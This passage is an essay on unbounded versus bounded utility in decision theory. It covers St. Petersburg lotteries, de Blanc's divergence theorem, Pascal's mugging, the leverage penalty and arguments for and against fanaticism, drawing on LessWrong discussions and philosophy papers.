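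The more damaging reply is that real beliefs may already resemble the St. Petersburg lottery. Christiano gives at least a 5 percent chance to a civilization that uses almost no energy per computation and so contains over 10¹⁰⁰ times as many happy lives as one might have expected. He gives perhaps a 20 percent chance that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can reach, and perhaps 5 percent that it runs through every possible set of physical constants. Each possibility would dominate the expected number of happy people, and they can be combined. Christiano also thinks that universes with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants, a number written as a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high, are only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than our own. An agent whose prior rules these beliefs out would have to regard them as a mistake that no evidence could justify.

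The other commenter was partly persuaded, but replied that regions beyond our reach should not affect our choices, and that physical limits on correcting errors would eventually stop a civilization from growing. This is a fair answer to the particular examples. Expected utility diverges only if the list of enormous possibilities is infinite and their sizes grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

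*What do you think about the St Petersburg problem now?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers the same point. One participant holds that distributions with finite expected value could explain any evidence we could ever gather. Another asks how anyone can be fully confident that the true distribution does not include, for example, a 0.0001 percent chance of a St. Petersburg lottery. Even that small a chance makes the expected value infinite, since each of the infinitely many prizes contributes at least a millionth of a unit. The agent with prior P avoids this only because it assigns the lottery a probability of exactly 0.

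### Open-minded priors

In 2007 Peter de Blanc proved that a large class of priors cannot avoid the divergence. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* describes an agent that interacts with an unknown environment by entering a natural number, which stands for an action, and getting back another, which stands for the result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem makes three assumptions:

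- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. A function is computable if some program calculates it.
- The agent gives each of these hypotheses a positive probability, and some computable function supplies a positive lower bound for these probabilities. The prior itself does not have to be computable.
- The agent's utilities for results are, in absolute value, at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

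Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. The proof compares how fast utilities can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink:

1. Number all the programs and pick an untried input k. Let B(n) be the largest result that any program up to number n gives for k. No computable function stays above B forever. The same is true of the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how much a program of a given size can do before it halts.
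2. Take the program that produces B(n) and build a new hypothesis from it. The new hypothesis agrees with every result so far, and for any other input it gives a result whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value.
3. The probability of this hypothesis has a computable lower bound, so 1 divided by the probability has a computable upper bound. For infinitely many n, B(n) is larger than that bound, and then the probability times the utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

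Since every computable function is a lower bound for itself, de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities under these priors if and only if it is bounded. If it is unbounded, its expected utilities diverge from the start, without any special evidence.

Favoring simple hypotheses does not by itself provide an escape, because an enormous number can have a very short description. Solomonoff's prior, for example, gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of about 1/2^ℓ. Under P, the outcome xₙ with n = 10¹⁰⁰ is as improbable as a hypothesis that takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to write down, yet "10¹⁰⁰" takes only a few characters.

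*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished online note, describes a program that reproduces everything you have observed so far and then simulates one long, happy life m↑↑↑m times. The program is about C + log₂ m bits long, where C is the same for every m, so its prior weight is about 2⁻ᶜ/m. If each simulated life adds equally to utility, the program's contribution to expected utility is proportional to (m↑↑↑m)/m, and the sum over all m diverges. The sum diverges even if C is huge, because C only changes it by a constant factor. Your past observations can't rule out any of these programs, because each one reproduces them.

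So an agent with u(xₙ) = 2ⁿ can keep P only by violating de Blanc's assumptions about hypotheses. It must give some computable hypotheses probability 0, or let their probabilities fall below every positive computable bound. Some defend such probabilities with a "leverage penalty" on hypotheses in which one agent's choice affects enormous numbers of people.

The theorem allows some unbounded utility functions. For any prior over countably many outcomes, utility can increase slowly enough that its expectation stays finite. Under de Blanc's priors, however, it must increase more slowly than every unbounded computable function, which rules out valuing every additional life equally.

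### Whether expected utility holds for the reachable lotteries

AlexMennen grants the agent its prior, but replies that P is still an infinite lottery and asks why its value should be 4. Spinu and Wakker (2012) note in *Expected Utility without Continuity* that the axioms leave the value of such a lottery "in principle free to choose". Closure in the strong topology would determine the value, but defenders of unbounded utility can't accept it.

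According to AlexMennen, people usually answer that it would be "weirdly discontinuous" for the expected utility rule to fail on lotteries that the agent ranks, though they can't say exactly what they mean. Or they point out that his counterexamples all treat some infinite lottery as better or worse than all of its outcomes. They suspect there is a theorem that every such counterexample must do this, but they can't point him to one.

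For reachable lotteries there is no such theorem. The following counterexample does not come from the thread. Under P, the probability of getting a prize beyond x_N is 1/3ᴺ. For any reachable lottery L, divide L's probability of a prize beyond x_N by 1/3ᴺ. As N grows, this ratio stays between 0 and some fixed number. Let the agent value L at its expected utility plus a bonus, which is the limit of the ratio. Where the ratio has no limit, a Banach limit takes its place. This is a rule that gives every bounded sequence a number, preserves sums and inequalities, and agrees with the ordinary limit whenever one exists. (Proving that such rules exist takes some form of the axiom of choice.)

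The bonus of a mixture is the corresponding mixture of the bonuses, so the agent's values respect mixtures and all four VNM axioms hold. Outcome dominance also holds, because if every outcome of L is at least as good as xₖ, then L's expected utility is at least u(xₖ) and the bonus only adds to it, and if every outcome is at most as good as xₖ, then L is finite and gets no bonus. But the ratio for P is 1 at every N, so the agent values P at 4 + 1 = 5. This is between u(x₂) = 4 and u(x₃) = 8, so P is neither better than all of its outcomes nor worse than all of them.

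This agent still violates Countable Independence, even among the reachable lotteries. It is indifferent between xₙ and a gamble with a ⅔ chance of xₙ₋₁ and a ⅓ chance of xₙ₊₁, because both are worth 2ⁿ. Suppose someone offers to replace every prize in P from x₂ onward with the equivalent gamble. The expected utility stays at 4, but every prize from x₃ onward becomes 11/9 times as likely, and the bonus rises from 1 to 11/9. So the agent would pay for this exchange beforehand, although it would pay nothing for it after learning which prize it had won.

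Truncation-continuity excludes the bonus directly. Let F be a finite lottery worth 4.5, such as a ⅞ chance of x₂ and a ⅛ chance of x₃. The agent prefers P to F. But truncating P at any prize gives a finite lottery worth less than 4, so no truncation is better than F.

Spinu and Wakker restate a theorem from Fishburn's 1975 paper that covers this situation. It applies to any set of lotteries that contains all the sure outcomes and is closed under finite mixtures and under learning that the outcome lies in a given range of the agent's ranking. If the agent's values respect mixtures, they equal expected utility on such a set exactly when the agent obeys outcome dominance and a close relative of truncation-continuity. Under Fishburn's version of truncation-continuity, if L is better than a finite lottery F, then for some x, L is still at least as good as F after the agent learns that L's outcome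 is no better than x. The bonus agent also violates this condition, which is a good candidate for what AlexMennen's opponents meant by "weirdly discontinuous".

They could also try to do without it by ranking more lotteries. Let Q give xₙ a probability proportional to 1/(n²2ⁿ). Its expected utility is about 2.8, but Q is unreachable because its probabilities shrink much more slowly than those of P. For any K, Q gives every sufficiently good prize more than K times its probability under P. The bonus comes entirely from the far end of P, so Q contains K portions that are each worth at least 1. By outcome dominance, the rest of Q can't have a negative value, so Q would be worth at least K for every K, which is impossible. An agent that ranks every lottery with a finite expected utility therefore cannot have the bonus. But the agent could never believe it faced Q, and the response starts from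 the idea that such lotteries don't matter.

Someone who accepts P and truncation-continuity can thus have unbounded utility and maximize expected utility over every reachable lottery. This requires a further premise about preferences and a prior that rules out some computable hypotheses. AlexMennen eventually set this line of argument aside, believing that concrete cases of bad behavior would persuade more people than questions about convergence.

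### Whether real agents need to care

The commenter who explained AlexMennen's 2013 post in terms of three vector spaces had "serious doubts" that any of these issues were relevant to real-world agents, and AlexMennen agreed. Another reader was less sure and thought the answer might depend on what happens when one restricts the priors an agent may have.

For the agents that AlexMennen constructed from the axiom of choice, the doubt seems right, since nobody could write down their preferences. The reader's question about priors is different. Under a prior of the kind de Blanc describes, an agent with a computable, unbounded utility function can't assign an expected utility to any action it has not already tried. Christiano met a similar difficulty in practice when trying to work out how valuable it is to speed up technological progress and how bad it would be if unaligned AI took over the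 world. With utility proportional to population, Christiano could find no sensible way to get coherent answers. This attempt, rather than the impossibility theorems, first turned Christiano against unbounded utility.

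## Pascal's mugging and the choice of a bound

AlexMennen turned to a concrete case, Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small payment and promises or threatens an enormous effect that is very unlikely to be real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, named the problem in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers to it in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In Bostrom's version, the contents of Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him. An unarmed mugger claims magical powers, and Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) to the man having them and keeping his word. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for the wallet, so Pascal expects to gain 100 days for the one he gives up. He hands the wallet over because he values every happy day equally, however many he already has.

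AlexMennen's 2013 argument does not apply to Pascal's mugging, because the mugger's offer has finitely many outcomes. The VNM theorem therefore covers it, and the offer's expected utility is finite. An agent with unbounded utility can evaluate the offer and will pay if the stakes are high enough. If Pascal had thought the promise a trillion times less likely, the mugger could have made up for it by promising a trillion times more.

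In 2017 AlexMennen published a second LessWrong post, which sets convergence aside and asks what people would do in particular cases.

### Unbounded utility as a claim about choices

AlexMennen first restates "my utility function is unbounded" without the technical terms: if you prefer A to B, then for any probability p above 0, however small, there is some outcome C so good that you would give up A for a lottery that yields C with probability p and B otherwise. To see why, set u(B) = 0 and u(A) = c. The lottery is worth p·u(C), which is more than c whenever u(C) is more than c/p. Some outcome always has utility above c/p if utility has no upper limit, but if there is a limit, no outcome does once p is small enough.

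In Pascal's mugging, a person can keep their money (A) or hand it over for a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of a reward, most likely losing it for nothing (B). An expected utility maximizer who would refuse this offer no matter how good the reward must have a utility function with an upper bound. Likewise, refusing to give in to a threat no matter how bad it is implies a lower bound. AlexMennen thinks that practically everyone would refuse whatever the stakes, and that people who refuse while claiming to have unbounded utility contradict themselves.

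Refusing the mugger implies bounded utility only if p, the probability that he keeps his promise, stays fixed as the stakes rise. Someone who finds a promise of 10²⁰ days a thousand times less credible than a promise of 10¹⁸ can refuse both and still have unbounded utility. So we can infer little about a person's utility from a refusal unless we know how credible they find the promise.

### A hundred times as many lives

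Another of AlexMennen's cases avoids that difficulty by fixing the probabilities. Humanity can either grow into a civilization of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90 percent chance of immediate extinction. He expects almost everyone to choose the first option. But many people who discuss Pascal's mugging assume what he calls the Linear Utility Hypothesis, that n copies of a valuable thing are worth n times as much as one copy, however large n is. Under that hypothesis, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10¹⁰² = 10¹⁰¹ lives, ten times as much as the safe option.

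A commenter objected that extinction is worse than a mere absence of lives. If extinction has utility −X, the gamble is worth 10¹⁰¹ − 0.9X, which is less than 10¹⁰⁰ when X is more than 10¹⁰¹. AlexMennen replied that a fixed penalty only postpones the problem, because if both populations were a million times larger, the gamble would again have the higher expected utility unless X were also a million times larger. The commenter answered that no number of lives would justify a 90 percent risk of extinction. AlexMennen called that a reasonable value judgment, but inconsistent with linearity.

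Someone else was inclined to take the gamble, and suspected that people who decline are comparing the exponents, 100 and 102, rather than the numbers themselves. AlexMennen accepted that insensitivity to large numbers is usually a bias. There is a good reason to value 10,000 lives ten times as much as 1,000, since both are tiny next to the world's population and a smooth utility function is nearly straight over that range. He had seen no comparable reason for value to scale in proportion at astronomical numbers.

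The case is evidence against linear utility, but it doesn't show that utility is bounded. If utility is the square root of the population, both options have an expected utility of 10⁵⁰. If it is the cube root, the safe option is better, even though the cube root is unbounded. Only refusing the gamble however high the stakes supports a bound, so the argument again depends on Pascal's mugging and on what people believe about the mugger.

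### The leverage penalty

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains refusing the mugger by the low probability that his promise is true. Penalizing complex hypotheses does not make this probability low enough, since enormous numbers can have short descriptions. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's figures are too small to cause trouble, because he would readily give a stranger's claim to such powers less than one chance in 10¹⁸. The mugger in his own example promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, a tower of exponents that also appears in Christiano's examples.

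The economist Robin Hanson suggested a further penalty. Among n people, only a few can be solely responsible for the fate of all the others, so a random person's chance of being in that position is roughly 1/n. The mugger's story therefore has a prior probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3, and naming a larger number lowers the probability in proportion. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. With this penalty alone, the offer is still worth about one life in expectation, which is worth more than the five dollars, so he combines it with the penalty for complexity. The combination should also make expected utility converge.

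The difficulty comes when the mugger offers evidence, for example by tearing open the sky. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could not favor any hypothesis by more than 10^(10²⁶) to 1, which is far less than 3↑↑↑3, so the agent remains certain that the man is lying. But if the evidence favors the mugger's story by a billion to one, the expected benefit rises to a billion lives, and the agent pays anyway. Yudkowsky felt "a bit nervous" about that. If the sky really opened, he would rather conclude that his original probability had been a mistake, but he would not conclude this just because someone asked him to imagine it. He admitted that this was incoherent and excused it on the grounds that his computing power was limited.

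AlexMennen's first criticism is that the penalty is not why people refuse. Suppose that after the sky opens, the mugger adds that if his story is true, so is some unlikely claim that you can bet on with a third party. Most people would then bet on that claim at sufficiently long odds, but someone who gave the story a probability near 1/3↑↑↑3 would ignore the remark. Because the bet is for ordinary money, it tests beliefs separately from how much anyone values astronomical numbers of lives.

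AlexMennen also rejects the excuse about computing power. If you think there is one chance in 10¹² that you will see the sky tear open, and that seeing it would raise your probability for the mugger's story to one in 1,000, then your probability for the story is already at least one in 10¹⁵. You have just done this calculation, so you had enough computing power for it. He concludes that Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying at odds of 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 shows that Yudkowsky's utility is bounded. The nervousness doesn't establish this, because a person can be nervous about paying and still pay, but AlexMennen's objection to the probabilities does not depend on that conclusion.

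### Copies of the person being mugged

The second criticism is that the leverage penalty doesn't give even an ideal agent with linear utility a reason to refuse. AlexMennen thinks such an agent should choose the policy with the best expected results before seeing any evidence, as in updateless decision theory. Suppose that 3↑↑↑3 copies of you exist, and a powerful being in disguise approaches one of them and will kill the rest unless that copy pays five dollars. Your policy decides the outcome whichever copy is approached, so you don't have to happen to be that copy, and the probability that your policy affects so many copies need not be as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. A policy of paying would then be worth far more than it costs.

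A commenter found the flaw in this argument, which leaves out the possibility of a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you and only ordinary frauds. If one copy in 10¹⁰ meets a fraud, a policy of paying costs five dollars 3↑↑↑3/10¹⁰ times. This world is vastly more probable than the one with the powerful being, and the loss grows with the population just as the benefit does. AlexMennen agreed and promised a follow-up.

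In *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, he adds a world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies, in which 3↑↑↑3 honest muggers each control 3↑↑↑3 lives. Paying is best again. Adding a world of that size with only frauds makes refusing best, adding a still larger world with honest muggers makes paying best, and so on. He compares asking whether to pay to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. Some readers of the 2017 post had decided that they ought to pay muggers, and he tells them that linear utility doesn't support this either, because it gives no coherent answer. He says it was a mistake to consider only a few salient outcomes, since the answer depends on which ones we select.

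So the attempt to argue without convergence ended up relying on it. The restatement of unbounded utility still holds, because it concerns preferences between finite lotteries with fixed probabilities. But AlexMennen had to withdraw the prediction that a person with linear utility, facing a real mugger and uncertain about the size of the universe, would simply pay.

AlexMennen allows one way to keep utility linear. If every experience has a share of importance, and all the shares in the universe add up to 1, utility can be proportional to total share and still be bounded. If an agent estimates its own share at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a mugger can control at most 10¹⁰⁰ times as much, unless the agent's share is far smaller than it thinks. But we have no strong reason to believe that such shares exist in physics, and AlexMennen sees no reason to invent them and care more about one region of space than another.

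### What a bound prevents

Suppose paying the mugger costs c in utility, the largest possible gain is G, and the agent assigns probability p to receiving it. The agent refuses whenever the expected gain pG is less than c, or equivalently whenever p is below c/G. If Bostrom's Pascal could gain at most a million happy days' worth of utility, the offer would be worth 10⁶/10¹⁶ of a happy day to him, or about nine microseconds of happiness. He would keep his wallet, and the mugger could not improve the offer by promising more.

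But with c = 1 and G = 1,000,000, Pascal still pays any mugger who promises the best possible outcome and has a better than one-in-a-million chance of delivering it. A bound limits what a mugger can offer, but it doesn't make the agent more skeptical of the offer.

This leads to the common complaint that no principle determines where the bound should be. A LessWrong commenter called bounded utility an uneasy compromise, since a high bound admits more muggings and a low one makes the agent pass up good chances of enormous rewards. Anyone who thinks human extinction is terrible mainly because it would destroy an enormous future needs a high bound, and so remains vulnerable to many muggings. In the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong defense of bounded utility, a reader raised a similar dilemma: a bound of ordinary size looks like insensitivity to scale, while one so large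 that it takes up-arrow notation to write makes no practical difference. The post's author put the bound far above any hopes for humanity, though not wildly higher.

The size of the bound means nothing by itself because the unit of utility is arbitrary. The meaningful quantity is the ratio c/G, which is the smallest chance of the best possible outcome for which someone would give up five dollars. This ratio depends on the person's preferences, which the VNM axioms don't specify, just as they don't specify how much better a sunny beach is than a museum for the day-tripper. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* offers an answer based on introspection. When its author imagines better and better utopias, the improvements shrink as the utopias approach an optimum, instead of staying the same size.

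But the shape of the curve causes problems of its own. Let the utility of n happy lives be n/(n + 10⁹), which rises toward 1. A future with a trillion lives then has utility 0.999, so an agent with this utility function would not accept a 0.2 percent risk of extinction to get 10³⁰ lives instead. No bound is acceptable to someone who believes that an additional happy life has the same value no matter how many others there are, because, as *Evaluating the Infinite* notes, an agent with bounded utility can't hold that view.

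### "Not up for grabs"

Yudkowsky defended such convictions against Vann McGee, who had constructed an infinite series of bets that ruins anyone with unbounded utility. In a simple version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Bet 1 loses 1 unit of utility if the first heads comes on toss 1 and gains 3 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 2 loses 4 on toss 2 and gains 9 on toss 3, bet 3 loses 10 on toss 3 and gains 21 on toss 4, and so on. Each gain is more than twice the loss and half as likely, so every bet is worth taking. But a person who takes them all ends up down exactly 1, whenever heads comes. The series requires payoffs that grow without limit, which bounded utility rules out.

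McGee conceded that nobody can place infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality were safe only for that reason. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … seems to equal either plus or minus infinity, depending on how we group its terms, yet nobody infers from this that there is a largest integer.

Yudkowsky replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He said he loves life without limit and would not give up that love to satisfy a theory of choice that is supposed to serve his goals. As proof, he said he would never prefer an 80.0001 percent chance of living N years, for any finite N, to an 80 percent chance of living forever plus a 0.0001 percent chance of living a googolplex years (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). But a bounded utility function also produces this preference if it gives eternal life the value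 1 and every finite life a value less than ½.

A person's preferences do require unbounded utility if, for every N, they would give up N certain years of life for a 50 percent chance of some longer life M, with immediate death otherwise. Another LessWrong user pointed out that someone with this preference always does better by planning one more such gamble, yet is sure to die early if they keep gambling until they lose. Christiano sympathized with Yudkowsky but replied that our intuitions about our utility function are open to revision even if the function itself is not.

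### The case for fanaticism

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to pay however long the odds. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability above 0 and any finite value v, some finite value V is so large that having that probability of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Most writers who discuss it treat it as a mistake, and Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, presents it as an apparent counterexample to maximizing expected value. Wilkinson argues that the alternatives are worse.

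He first questions the intuition AlexMennen relies on. In experiments, jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. If we are this bad at small probabilities, we may have little reason to trust our certainty that we shouldn't pay the mugger.

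Wilkinson's next argument uses a series of small trades, a version of which appears in Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* (2025). Someone offers you ten years of happy life with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the chance by 0.1 percent. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die soon. If utility is bounded, the trades stop being worthwhile once a life is worth more than 99.9 percent of the best possible one, because no additional years justify another 0.1 percent risk. Wilkinson admits that many people would consider this a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism.

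Wilkinson also thinks that bounded utility makes choices depend unjustifiably on scale. An agent whose utility for n lives is n/(n + 10⁹) prefers 10¹⁰⁰ lives for certain to a 10 percent chance of 10¹⁰². If both numbers are divided by 10⁹⁸, the preference reverses, and the agent prefers a 10 percent chance of 10,000 lives to 100 for certain. Wilkinson sees no reason for the ranking to change if value simply adds up. But a defender of bounded utility denies that the value of lives to the agent simply adds up, so this objection mostly restates the disagreement.

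His objection from Egyptology is harder to dismiss. If the same function applies to all the happy lives there ever are, the choice between a billion additional lives for certain and a 50 percent chance of ten billion depends on how many people have already lived happily. If nobody has lived before, the certain billion is better, with a value of 0.5 against 0.45 for the gamble. If a hundred billion people have already lived happily, the curve is flatter but almost straight over this range, so the gamble is more than four times as good. The agent would therefore need to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today, even though it cannot affect what happened there.

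AlexMennen thinks distant events are sometimes relevant. If you can save only Alice or Bob, and you learn that an exact copy of Alice is safely on her way to another planet, he thinks this favors saving Bob, who would otherwise be gone altogether. That is plausible for copies, but the ancient Egyptians were not copies of anyone alive now. An agent could avoid the problem by applying the bound only to the difference its own actions make, but it would then no longer rank options by how good the whole world would be.

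Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) raises a further problem. If the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, a bounded theory can recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. For example, one coin toss might decide whether a billion people all get ten extra years of life or all get none, while the alternative gives each of them four years. Everyone expects more years from the toss, but an agent whose utility levels off as the total number of years grows can prefer the alternative.

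### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One can also reject the mugger's offer by treating very small probabilities as zero. D'Alembert and Buffon proposed this in the eighteenth century, and several philosophers have revived it. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* thought it more natural than bounding utility, because it lets someone value saving a billion lives for certain a thousand times as much as saving a million, yet give almost no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the billion.

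Ignoring chances below some threshold conflicts with the VNM axioms even for finite lotteries, and the threshold is at least as arbitrary as a bound on utility. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million and prefers a one-in-500,000 chance of saving a city to nothing. If each option is mixed with a 90 percent chance of nothing, the chance of saving the city falls to one in five million. The agent ignores that chance and the preference disappears, which violates independence. The agent is also indifferent between nothing and a free one-in-two-million chance of saving the city, even though the free chance is at least as good in every possible case and better in some.

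Applying the rule to each outcome separately is worse still. In a raffle with ten million tickets and a different valuable prize for each, every prize falls below the threshold, so the agent values a random ticket at nothing even though the ticket is certain to win a prize. A commenter on AlexMennen's 2017 post avoided this by ignoring a set of possibilities only if their combined probability is small, and made the threshold depend on how often the decision recurs. A risk of one in ten million is negligible on a single car journey, but over ten million journeys it makes at least one accident more likely than not. The agent then has to decide which journeys to count together and whether to include other people's. An agent with bounded utility doesn't face that question, because it weights every risk by its probability, however small.
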